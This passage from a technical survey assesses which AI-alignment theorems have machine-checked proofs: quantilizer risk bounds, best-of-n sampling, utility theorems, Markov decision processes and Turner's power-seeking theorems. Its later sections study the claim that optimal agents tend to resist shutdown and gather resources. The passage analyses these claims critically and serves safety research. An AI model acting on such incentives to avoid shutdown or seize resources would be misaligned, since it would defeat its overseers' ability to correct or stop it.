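"Pick from the best tenth" is incomplete as a definition because it doesn't say how to treat an action that falls only partly in that tenth. Suppose the better of two actions has base probability 0.05, the other has 0.95, and q = 0.1. The best tenth contains all of the first action and a small part of the second. A program that handles only whole actions has to either take the first alone, which makes it 20 times as likely as before and breaks the bound, or keep both, which reproduces the base distribution. The definition above splits the second action, so each action gets probability 1/2. This makes the first exactly ten times as likely as before and the second about half as likely.

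Ties cause a less obvious problem. Carey defines the cut through a utility threshold, the smallest M for which actions with utility above M have total probability at most q. The cut action has utility M, but several actions may have that utility. Suppose two actions have utility 0 and base probabilities 0.94 and 0.01, and a third has utility 1 and base probability 0.05. With q = 0.1, the threshold is 0. If the action with probability 0.01 is ranked second, the definition as written allows it to be the cut action. It then gets probability 1/2, which is 50 times its base probability. Cutting by accumulated probability, as in the proof above, avoids this problem.

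*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repairs this differently, by dividing the leftover probability among all tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. Its threshold is an infimum, the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers. For q = 1 that set contains every real number, so the infimum is −∞ on paper, but Mathlib defines the infimum of such a set of reals as 0. A literal translation would therefore drop every action with negative utility, although the quantilizer should copy the base distribution when q = 1.

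A formalizer could also prove too little. The second step of the proof compares two finite sums, which Mathlib's lemma `Finset.sum_le_sum` covers. A Lean theorem that assumed Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q would compile easily, but it wouldn't involve utility or quantiles. A faithful formalization has to define the quantilizer and derive that inequality.

With infinitely many actions, the inequality may hold trivially, because every single action can have probability 0 under both distributions. The theorem must then state that Q(E) ≤ D(E)/q for every measurable set E of actions. Equivalently, Q must have a density of at most 1/q with respect to D. Utility must be measurable so that the set of actions with utility above M has a probability, and cost must be measurable so that it has an average. Mathlib has the necessary measures and densities, and its `lintegral`, which integrates functions with values in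 [0, ∞], also covers infinite expected costs.

This kind of care would have caught an error in a neighbouring theorem in Carey's paper, which deals with a hidden reward that can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c. Carey first proves that copying the base distribution loses at most k on average. The next theorem, as printed, gives two upper limits on what any strategy can guarantee and claims that both hold. If the visible reward is always 0, k = 1 and c = 10, copying guarantees −1 by the first theorem, but the second implies that no strategy can guarantee more than −10. The mistake is in the proof, which treats a weighted average of two numbers as no greater than either, when it is only no greater than the larger one. Lean would have rejected that step. With the ­step corrected, Carey's conclusion still holds that the best guarantee in this setting comes from either maximizing or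 copying.

### Several steps in a row

The bound applies to a single choice. If the system quantilizes separately at each of n steps, each step can multiply the probability of an action by up to 1/q, so a sequence of n actions can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. With q = 0.01 and a base cost of 0.00001 for the whole sequence, the bound is 0.001 for one step, 0.1 for two and 10 for three. If the cost is the probability of a disaster, the three-step bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

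The worst case can occur, for example, when a disaster requires the same risky move five times in a row and a person makes that move with probability 0.1 each time, independently. The base probability of disaster is then 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. If the move has the highest utility at every step, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately makes it every time, and the disaster is certain. Quantilizing once over complete five-step plans, with the same q, keeps the probability at or below 0.0001. To limit the overall increase to a factor of 10 with separate choices, each step would need q = 0.1^(1/5) ≈ 0.63, which allows little optimization at any single step.

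Ranking complete plans takes a lot of computation because their number grows exponentially with their length. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives a faster method for some problems. It uses finite Markov decision processes, which model sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The unknown cost is a penalty on states, and the bound depends on how much more of its time the policy spends in each state than a reference policy does. The factor then applies to the whole run. Kosoy shows that an algorithm can find the exact best policy in polynomial time when the weight given to rewards falls by a fixed proportion at each step.

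### Best-of-n and other ways to stay close to a base policy

Developers of language models often use a simpler relative of quantilization called best-of-n. They sample n answers from a base model and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. The kept answer can be harmful only if at least one of the n samples is, so the probability of harm is at most n times the probability that a single sample is harmful. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cost factor as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

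*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the exact density when no two answers tie. An answer at percentile u of the base model's scores becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, a factor that never exceeds n. The kept answer beats a fresh sample from the base model with probability n/(n+1), or 99.0% for n = 100. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 wins 99.5% of the time, as expected from its optimality. These formulas are only approximate for real models, which have discrete outputs. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that if no answer has probability above δ, the win rate is off by at most (n − 1)δ/2.

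Many training methods instead control the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that for best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100. But a limit on the average is much weaker than a limit on every ratio. If the disaster has a base probability of one in 100,000, best-of-100 causes it at most one time in 1,000. A policy that causes it 37% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model also has a KL divergence of about 3.6.

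The cost bound also limits the damage from an inaccurate reward model. Let the cost be the reward model's squared error, with an average of ε² under the base model. Under best-of-n that average is at most nε², so the average absolute error is at most √n·ε. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a lower bound on how much true reward best-of-n can lose, and it has the same form up to logarithmic factors. Growth proportional to √n therefore seems to be the right order in the worst case.

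For sequential problems, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence between the state-action pairs that two policies visit, which is the average of the probability ratio minus 1. The paper gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when the proxy reward does, provided that the new policy visits only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits. If the ratio is at most 1/q, the divergence is at most 1/q − 1. In practice the ratios must be estimated from data, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bounds the error of such an estimate.

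### Verdict

The cost bound is ready to check, and so is the optimality theorem for finitely many actions with unbounded costs. No formal proof of either seems to be public. The most similar formal proof is a Lean proof, largely written by an AI system, of a conjecture about natural latents, which are variables that capture what several observations have in common. In the discussion of *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a reader who had independently formalized the same conjecture reports that a little extra code adapts that proof to their version. Formalizing both definitions of a quantilizer, by accumulated probability and by threshold, would allow a similar cross-check.

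The bound limits a quantilizer's risk to 1/q times the risk of the base distribution. It guarantees safety only if the base risk is already tiny, and because that premise is informal, the safety of quantilizers is not a theorem. Confirming with 95% confidence that the base distribution's disaster rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 samples without a disaster, and somebody has to judge correctly whether each sample is one. If the base distribution is a language model's imitation of people, the theorem applies to the model's risk, and the model may make mistakes that people don't.

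Experimental results haven't matched the theory closely either. Carey compared quantilizers with imitators and maximizers on three simulated tasks, using neural networks trained on human play. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three, but they clearly beat the imitators only in Hopper, a task where a simulated leg learns to hop, and only with q = 0.01. The theorem's guarantee didn't apply to Hopper, but it did apply to a pinball game where the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators.

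## Utility theorems and decision processes in proof libraries

A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, and so do most of the idealised agents in alignment theory. The usual justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that an agent whose choices between risky options obey four axioms behaves as if it maximized the average of some numerical score. Proof libraries now include that theorem and the basic theory of sequential choice, but other parts of decision theory still seem to lack machine-checked proofs.

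### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. Write p ≽ q if the agent likes lottery p at least as much as q, p ~ q if it is indifferent between them, and p ≻ q if it strictly prefers p. The mixture αp + (1 − α)r gives lottery p with probability α and lottery r otherwise. The axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
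- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, then q ~ αp + (1 − α)r for some α from 0 to 1.
- Independence: for every r and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1, p ≽ q holds if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

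The proof constructs the utility function u. Suppose a traveller's train may be punctual, an hour late or cancelled. A punctual train is the best outcome and gets utility 1, and a cancelled train is the worst and gets utility 0. By continuity, some gamble between these two outcomes is as good as a guaranteed delay. If that gamble has a 70% chance of a punctual train, the delay gets utility 0.7. By independence, the gamble can replace the delay in any lottery. A lottery with a 50% chance of a punctual train and a 50% chance of a delay is therefore as good as one with an 85% chance of a punctual train and a 15% chance of a cancellation. Every lottery reduces in this way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the traveller prefers the gamble with the higher chance of the best outcome.

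In *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) proved both directions of the theorem in Isabelle for finitely many outcomes, using almost 2,400 lines and more than 120 lemmas. The work is still in the Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's public collection, with an outline from February 2026.

In the Isabelle theory *Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, Parsert states the independence axiom for 0 < α ≤ 1 and proves that excluding α = 1 makes no difference. Allowing α = 0 would make the axiom useless, because both mixtures would equal the shared lottery r, and every lottery would then have to be at least as good as every other. Parsert also proves a mirrored lemma, with r written first, and remarks that the literature never mentions it although its proof isn't trivial.

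### An axiom that excludes every preference

A 2025 paper formalizes the theorem in Lean 4 and presents it as a foundation for AI alignment. Its continuity axiom is different. If p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, there must be α and β strictly between 0 and 1 with

αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

Textbooks use a similar axiom that requires p ≻ q ≻ r, but the weaker premise in the Lean paper allows q = p. If p and q are both a punctual train and r is a cancelled one, the axiom implies that some gamble with a real risk of cancellation is strictly better than a guaranteed punctual train. Independence implies that the gamble is worse, because it replaces part of p with something worse. The two axioms are compatible only if the agent has no strict preferences.

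As printed, the Lean axioms describe only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries. The existence theorem is true of these agents, since a utility of 0 for every outcome represents total indifference. The kernel can still accept the theorem, even though it doesn't apply to any agent that prefers one lottery to another.

One lemma in the paper finds the α for which the mixture of p and r is as good as q. Its proof derives α < 1, which is wrong when q = p, because α should then be 1.

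The Isabelle theorem avoids this problem because it also proves the converse, that every utility function produces preferences satisfying the axioms. The Lean paper says that preferences based on utility were checked against all the axioms, but the code it prints for this check tests only independence. A test of continuity would have failed for any utility function that isn't constant.

### Does the theorem guarantee alignment?

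The Lean paper then defines an AI with "aligned" preferences as a structure, a record whose fields a user must fill in. The fields include the AI's preferences, a human's preferences, a deference principle and a safety constraint. The last two are conditions the user has to prove for a particular AI. The paper doesn't derive them from the utility theorem.

In words, the deference principle says that if people prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r, the AI should like p at least as much as q. With H for the human and A for the AI, the printed code says something else:

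if p ≽ᴴ r implies q ≽ᴴ r for every r, then p ≽ᴬ q.

The code swaps p and q in the premise. The human ranks p at least as high as itself, so setting r = p turns the premise into q ≽ᴴ p. The formal principle therefore requires the AI to rank p at least as high as q when the human ranks q at least as high as p. Suppose the human gives a punctual train utility 1 and a cancelled train utility 0. An AI with the opposite utilities satisfies the principle, and an AI that shares the human's utilities violates it.

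The safety constraint requires that for every lottery p with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery q with q ≽ᴬ p. But q can be p itself, so every AI with complete preferences satisfies the constraint, including one that ranks guaranteed catastrophe highest. The structure also inherits the faulty continuity axiom, so only an AI that is indifferent between all outcomes meets the whole definition as printed.

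All three slips are easy to repair. Continuity needs the stricter premise, the deference principle needs p and q swapped, and the safety constraint needs a strictly better q. If the human maximizes the expectation of a utility function u that isn't constant, and some outcome is catastrophic, the repaired definition requires the AI's utility function to be a·u + b with a > 0, which gives the AI the same preferences as the human. That is a reasonable definition of alignment, but it gives no method for building such an AI or recognising one.

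The paper explicitly allows for people with inconsistent preferences, who are a harder case. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the repaired principle does not determine how the AI should rank the three, because there is no pair in which the person prefers the first option to everything they prefer the second to.

A more serious fault is that the section on learning rewards declares a false axiom, from which Lean could prove anything. The axiom is that a reward model's preferences are complete and transitive if the model agrees with a nonempty dataset that never lists a pair of lotteries in both orders. In the code, a reward model contains a utility function and a preference relation. The relation is computed from utility by default, but a user can supply another. The relation "p is preferred to q whenever they differ" agrees with every dataset the axiom covers, but it isn't complete,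 because it doesn't rank p at least as high as itself. The default relation needs no axiom, since comparisons between real numbers are complete and transitive whatever the data.

A function meant to extract a utility function from preferences returns 0 for every outcome. The paper calls it a placeholder, but 0 is always a correct answer under the continuity axiom as printed. A comment in the code lists example outputs such as 0.85 for Apple shares, which this function could not have produced.

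The claimed alignment guarantees don't follow, and fixing the code wouldn't change that. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about consistency between choices, so an agent that wants to cancel every train can satisfy all four axioms just as well as one that wants trains to run on time.

### Markov decision processes

While lotteries describe a single choice, a Markov decision process describes a sequence of them. At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy specifies an action for each state. Its value V(s) is the expected sum of all future rewards from s, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1.

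For finitely many states and actions, the best achievable value V* satisfies Bellman's equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)].

Value iteration starts with any guess for the optimal value function V* and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, computed from the current guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ < 1, so the guesses converge to V*. Choosing an action that attains the equation's maximum at V* in each state gives an optimal policy.

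Suppose a machine earns 1 per step if run gently or 2 if run hard, but each step of running it hard has a one-half chance of breaking it for good. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, running it gently is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and running it hard is worth 2/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 3.6. With γ = 0.4, running it hard is better, at 2.5 against 1.7. Value iteration from 0 with γ = 0.9 gives 2, 2.9 and 3.61 in the first three rounds. Running the machine hard looks better in the first two rounds, and running it gently does from the third. After 66 rounds the error is certain to be below 0.01.

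Several basic results about Markov decision processes have formal proofs. In 2021 Maximilian Schäffeler and Mohammad Abdulaziz added discounted rewards to an existing Isabelle theory of these processes. They proved Bellman's equation and the existence of an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. A companion entry contains verified, executable versions of value iteration and policy iteration, which improves a policy step by step. CertRL, a Coq (now Rocq) project from the same year, contains proofs that both algorithms converge for finite processes.

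Q-learning is harder to treat because the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action, and after each step moves that estimate a fraction η of the way towards r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b), where r is the reward just received. The estimates converge with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the fractions have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

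*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) appears to formalize this convergence result in Lean. It uses the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. Roughly, a nonnegative random quantity converges under this theorem if its expected increases, given the past, have a finite total. The classical convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action, so it doesn't cover the neural networks that replace the table in most modern systems.

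*TorchLean* (2026), a Lean framework for formalizing neural networks, defines Markov decision processes whose states and actions may be continuous. It requires rewards to be measurable and the discount factor γ to be below 1, and includes a small grid world with its own Bellman operator. It also accepts records of runs from outside simulators, but Lean checks only their format before using them.

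The definition needs both restrictions. With γ = 1, a reward of 1 at every step has an infinite total, but Mathlib defines the sum of a divergent real series as 0. A formalization that allowed γ = 1 could therefore rank the best policy below one that earns a single reward and stops. This matters for the power-seeking theorems, some of which concern γ close to 1. With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal policy. If the agent can pick any number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its reward, it could always have picked a larger one.

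### Games and economics in EconCSLib

The broadest Lean collection on strategic behaviour comes from economics and computer science. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library for formalizing research papers with language models. By July 2026, the library contained 20 fully formalized papers, 14 of them Garg's own, and nearly a million lines of Lean. Its shared modules cover auctions, matching markets, voting and fair division, and its probability module includes Markov decision processes. Four more papers are only partly formalized. Two need results from computational complexity, one needs a theory of Poisson processes and stopping times, and one needs a convergence theorem for an optimization method.

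Garg designed the library for researchers who don't know Lean. A language model writes the definitions, statements and proofs, and Lean checks the proofs. Formalizing one paper uses about a week's quota on a $200-a-month subscription.

Each paper has a short file containing only its definitions and theorem statements. People can compare this file with the original paper in a dashboard that records their decisions. A language model separately checks whether the file covers every statement and translates each one accurately. A diagram shows how the results depend on each other, and a report lists added assumptions, changed proofs and any mistakes found in the original.

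This saves reviewers from reading perhaps a hundred thousand lines of proof, but a theorem in the short file may use definitions from the shared library, which Garg says people have not validated. Such definitions could mislead reviewers. For example, the statement of the Lean utility theorem reads correctly to anyone who assumes that the continuity axiom is the usual one.

Garg calls the project experimental and leaves open what role shared libraries will play once models can write most of the code, and how to run this one as an open project. Reviewing the translations still requires contributors who can read Lean. A separate library by Bei and colleagues, also called EconCSLib, takes a slower approach in which human experts write the main definitions and statements, and language models help with the proofs. Garg hopes to use its definitions in future.

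### What seems to be missing

No formal proof of Savage's theorem seems to be public. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world. For acts with finitely many possible outcomes, expected utility is a finite sum, so the theorem looks ready to check. The general version is harder because Mathlib's standard integral assumes measures that add up over infinite sequences of disjoint events, while Savage's probabilities need to add up only over finitely many.

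Causal and evidential decision theory also seem to have no formal development. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to leave a second box with $1,000 untouched. Evidential decision theory conditions on the choice, so if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Causal decision theory holds the contents fixed, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more. Lean could check either calculation, but not which formula a rational agent should use. Existing theorems derive each kind of expected utility from axioms about preference, and formalizing them would at least show what each theory assumes.

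Default values would also affect a formalization of evidential decision theory. In Mathlib, conditioning on an event of probability 0 gives a measure that is 0 everywhere, so an agent certain that it won't take some action would compute an expected utility of 0 for that action. If its intended action has an expected utility of −1, the agent would rank the excluded action higher, even if that action would be disastrous.

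The third apparent gap is partially observed processes, in which the agent sees only clues about the current state. Models of an AI that is unsure what people want often have this form. The agent can treat its probabilities as the state. For example, if a sensor that is right 80% of the time indicates twice that a door is open, the agent's probability that it is open rises from 50% to 80% and then to about 94%. Even with two physical states there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so theorems about finite processes don't apply directly. But Bellman's argument still works, and Mathlib has the fixed-point theorem it uses.

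### Verdict

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for finitely many outcomes has been checked in Isabelle. For finite discounted decision processes, the existence of optimal policies and the convergence of value iteration have also been checked, and the convergence of Q-learning probably has been too. Savage's theorem for acts with finitely many outcomes and the basic theory of finite partially observed processes could be checked with the existing libraries, but Savage's general theorem cannot be checked until the libraries are extended. A proof assistant cannot check the claim that an agent is aligned because it satisfies the utility axioms, or the claim that causal or evidential decision theory is the right account of rational choice, because neither is a theorem.

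## The power-seeking theorems

An agent that satisfies the utility axioms can have any goal, so the axioms alone aren't enough to predict what it will do. Many people who worry about advanced AI still expect part of its behaviour to be predictable. A machine that makes paperclips and one that proves theorems would both do better if they stayed switched on and had more money, so both have a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

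*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of the thesis as theorems about Markov decision processes. It proves that in processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, in particular, to avoid shutdown. The proofs use a counting argument, and "most" has a technical meaning that is easy to misread.

### A measure of power

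A delivery robot starts at its depot. It can switch itself off for good, or drive to a junction and from there to one of three towns, A, B or C, where it stays for good. The process has six states: the depot, off, the junction and the three towns. The available moves are fixed, and only the reward function, which gives each state a number, varies.

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent does on average over many reward functions:

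POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here D is a probability distribution over reward functions R, γ is the discount factor, and V*_R(s, γ) is the best value the agent can achieve from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose the rewards of the six states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Once the robot is off, it receives the same reward forever, so the off state has POWER 1/2. From the junction it can go to the best of three towns, and the largest of three rewards averages 3/4, so the junction has POWER 3/4. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average, so driving to the junction seeks more POWER than switching off.

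A different distribution can reverse this. If D always puts the whole reward on the off state, off has the highest POWER. A general theorem therefore needs either a reason to prefer one distribution or a way to cover them all.

Seeking POWER also does not always coincide with acting optimally. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. POWER is an average, so large gains under a minority of reward functions can raise it, while the probability that an action is optimal does not depend on the size of the gain. The paper therefore has separate theorems about which actions tend to seek POWER and which tend to be optimal.

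### The counting argument

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting its values among the states. Suppose for now that the robot maximizes its average reward in the long run, so that only its final state matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four possible final states (off, A, B and C) in 24 ways. The robot switches itself off in the 6 cases where the off state has reward 4, and drives to a town in the other 18.

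Counting cases like this works only for small examples. The general proof uses a swap. If switching off is optimal under an assignment, exchanging the rewards of off and A gives town A the highest reward, so driving becomes optimal. Two different assignments can't produce the same result, because repeating the swap restores the original. The swap pairs each of the 6 assignments in which switching off is optimal with a different assignment in which driving is optimal, so driving must be optimal at least as often.

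This argument works for every reward function because it doesn't depend on the numbers 1 to 4. It requires only a swap that turns each assignment favouring switching off into one favouring driving. Swapping the reward for switching off with B's gives 6 more assignments that favour driving, and swapping it with C's gives another 6. The three sets of 6 don't overlap, because each swap puts the top reward in a different town, so together they make up the 18.

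The orbits in the paper permute the rewards of all six states, including the depot and the junction, which gives 720 permutations when the rewards are distinct. The rewards of the depot and the junction don't affect the long-run average, so driving is optimal for the same proportion of permutations, 540 of the 720.

The off state is not unusually unattractive compared with town A, because the robot also ends up somewhere other than A in 18 cases out of 24. Turner and colleagues' corollary is general: agents that maximize average reward tend not to end up in any given state where they could stay forever. Shutdown matters because a machine that has been shut down can't leave that state.

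The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. If the robot could switch off in any of four parking bays, and each bay counted as a separate state, four of the seven final states would be off states. Switching off would then be optimal for four-sevenths of the permutations.

### What "most" means when there are ties

Turner and colleagues apply the same idea to distributions over reward functions, whose orbits also come from permuting states. A single reward function counts as a distribution that gives it probability 1. Let f₁(D) and f₂(D) be two quantities to compare, such as the probabilities under D that driving and switching off are optimal. Then f₁ is at least f₂ "for most distributions" if every orbit satisfies

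number of D′ in the orbit with f₁(D′) > f₂(D′) ≥ number of D′ in the orbit with f₁(D′) < f₂(D′).

Ties count on neither side. This matters because an action counts as optimal if at least one optimal policy takes it, so two actions can both be optimal with probability 1. For example, if all states have the same reward, every action is optimal, the orbit has one member, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0.

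The common summary of the definition, "at least half of each orbit", is correct for "at least as good" but not for "strictly better". Suppose one state has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. The orbit has six members, one for each place the reward could be. For a robot that maximizes average reward, driving is strictly better in three of them and switching off is strictly better in one. The other two are ties, because they put the reward on the depot or the junction, where the robot can't stay. If the roads passed through 94 more states where the robot can't stay, there would be 96 ties, so driving would be at least as good in 99 cases out of 100 but strictly better in only three.

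Repeated rewards make the orbit smaller, but each distinct reward function in it arises from the same number of permutations, so counting functions gives the same proportions as counting permutations.

### Why the symmetry has to be exact

The theorem about average reward applies to the robot because each final state is a single state that the robot can reach with certainty. Suppose instead that its steering is slightly unreliable, so that when it heads for one town, it arrives there with probability 99% and in each of the other two with probability 0.5%. Let the rewards of the final states be 3, 2, 1 and −1,000.

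The robot drives in the 6 assignments where the off state has the reward −1,000. In the other 18, one of the towns has that reward. Whichever way the robot drives, it has at least a 0.5% chance of ending up in that town, which lowers its expected reward by about 5 or more, and this outweighs anything it could gain by driving. With an error rate of 1%, switching off is therefore optimal in 18 of the 24 assignments, which reverses the earlier count.

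This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the options under one action to include an exact copy of the options under the other, obtained by swapping states in pairs. Switching off leads to one state with probability 1, and no swapping of states turns that into a mixture of 99%, 0.5% and 0.5%. Turner and colleagues mention that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to satisfy, and leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work. The example suggests that a theorem about approximate copies would need a limit on how extreme the rewards can be.

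Discounting makes the condition stricter because the options are then entire paths, described by how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. Switching off puts the robot in one state from the first step on, whereas driving to a town takes it through the junction first, so no pairing of states makes the two paths match.

The result itself can fail, not just the proof. With γ = 0.5, driving is better when the average of the junction's reward and the best town's reward exceeds the reward for being off. If the six rewards are −1, −10, −100, −1,000, −10,000 and −100,000, they are so far apart that the lower of the two averaged rewards determines which option is better. Driving is then better only if being off has a lower reward than both the junction and the best town. This happens in 324 of the 720 permutations, and switching off is optimal in the other 396.

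The symmetry is restored if the robot can wait at the junction forever, because swapping the off and junction states then matches the two paths. With this option added and the rewards unchanged, each action is optimal for 360 permutations, which is the weakest result consistent with the theorem.

A formal statement therefore needs several hypotheses that an informal summary tends to omit.

| Hypothesis | Role |
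|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions | Makes orbits finite, so that their members can be counted, and guarantees an optimal policy |
| Fixed transitions and a fully observed state | Lets every reward function face the same set of options |
| Rewards that depend only on the state | Allows a permutation of states to act on rewards |
| Bounded rewards, for theorems about POWER | Ensures that the average in the definition exists |
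| An exact copy of one set of options inside the other | Supplies the swap |
| A stated discount rate or the average-reward criterion | Determines what counts as an option |

Setting γ = 1, as in the last row, may mean maximizing average reward or following the policies that remain optimal as γ approaches 1. If only the junction has a reward, every policy has a long-run average reward of 0, so driving and switching off tie under the first meaning. But driving is strictly better for every γ between 0 and 1, so it is better under the second. Turner and colleagues define both notions and prove the theorem about final states for average reward.

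The formula for POWER has a similar problem at γ = 0 and γ = 1, where POWER is defined on paper as a limit. A literal translation into Lean would instead give every state a POWER of 0 at both values, at γ = 0 because Lean evaluates 1/0 as 0, and at γ = 1 because the factor 1 − γ is 0. This would affect a theorem that compares states at γ = 1. Its claim that a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions would become trivially true, and its claim that the reverse fails when one state has strictly more options would become false.

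### A lemma about finite sets

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality from the argument. It considers any decision procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of choosing each set of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that, whenever the procedure is more likely to choose A than B under θ, it is more likely to choose B than A under φ·θ. Every orbit then contains at least as many parameters that make B more likely than A as parameters that make A more likely than B.

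The earlier paper left open whether a million symmetries create a stronger tendency than one. Turner and Tadepalli showed that they can. Suppose n permutations each reverse the preference, and the new parameters are all permitted and distinct. Then at least n times as many parameters in each orbit favour B. The robot's three swaps satisfy these conditions, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

Very different procedures meet the definition. A robot that always goes to the final state with the lowest reward is as retargetable as one that goes to the highest, and it too avoids shutdown in 18 cases out of 24. A robot that ignores rewards and picks a final state uniformly at random also meets the definition, and it avoids shutdown with probability 3/4 under every parameter. A robot that always switches itself off is not retargetable. The random case shows that the result assumes very little about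 intelligence or goals. Its conclusion can also be weak, since the random robot has a "tendency to seek power" only because three of the four final states avoid shutdown.

The lemma behind the single-permutation result doesn't mention states, actions or rewards. In Lean it could read as follows, where O is the orbit and a and b are the strengths of the tendencies towards A and B:

```
theorem orbit_count {Θ : Type*} (O : Finset Θ) (φ : Θ → Θ)
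    (a b : Θ → ℝ)
    (inj : Function.Injective φ)
    (closed : ∀ θ ∈ O, φ θ ∈ O)
    (flip : ∀ θ ∈ O, b θ < a θ → a (φ θ) < b (φ θ)) :
    (O.filter fun θ => b θ < a θ).card ≤
      (O.filter fun θ => a θ < b θ).card := by
  sorry
```

The hypotheses are that φ never sends two parameters to the same place (`inj`), stays inside the orbit (`closed`), and reverses the preference (`flip`). The conclusion is an inequality between the sizes of two finite sets. Mathlib's `Finset.card_le_card_of_injOn` proves this inequality whenever an injective function maps the first set into the second, so a few lines should be enough to replace the `sorry`. The version with n permutations needs a little more work to show that the n images don't overlap.

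Writing the lemma in this form exposes a gap in the first paper. The paper assumes that φ reverses the preference for every distribution in some class, but it counts over whole orbits, which may extend outside that class. Suppose the class contains only the reward function that gives 1 to being off and 0 to everything else. Driving is never preferred within this class, so the assumption holds vacuously. The lemma would then imply that switching off is optimal at least as often as driving across the orbit, but driving is optimal three times as often.

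The missing condition is that the class must contain every permutation of its members. Turner and Tadepalli state it in a footnote to their own definition. The gap doesn't affect the main theorems of the first paper, because they use the class of all distributions or the class of all bounded ones, and both satisfy the condition.

### What remains for the theorems about optimal policies

The counting follows from the lemma, but a proof is still needed that a symmetry of the process produces a map with the `flip` property. For this, Turner and colleagues write a policy's value as a sum over states, where each term is the discounted time spent in a state multiplied by the reward there. Permuting the states in both factors leaves the sum unchanged. Therefore, if the options after driving include a copy of the options after switching off, the best value of driving under the permuted rewards is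 at least the best value of switching off under the original rewards.

Suppose that switching off is strictly better under R. After the permutation, driving is worth at least what switching off was worth before. The permutation swaps states in pairs, so applying it twice changes nothing. By the same inequality, switching off is therefore now worth at most what driving was worth before. This makes driving strictly better after the permutation, as the lemma requires. For the theorems about optimality, the permutation must also preserve the set of the agent's remaining options.

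The limit as γ approaches 1 takes more work. In a finite process, the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios either agree everywhere or cross only finitely often, so for any given reward function the set of optimal policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. The proofs use linear algebra, polynomials, finite permutations and elementary measure theory, all of which Mathlib has. Isabelle's formal results about finite decision processes show that the existence of optimal policies is no obstacle either. The remaining task is long, since the paper's proof appendix has about fifty numbered definitions and results, but it doesn't seem to need any new theory.

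### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad asks how far such theorems support the fear that AI will take control from humanity. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
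- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

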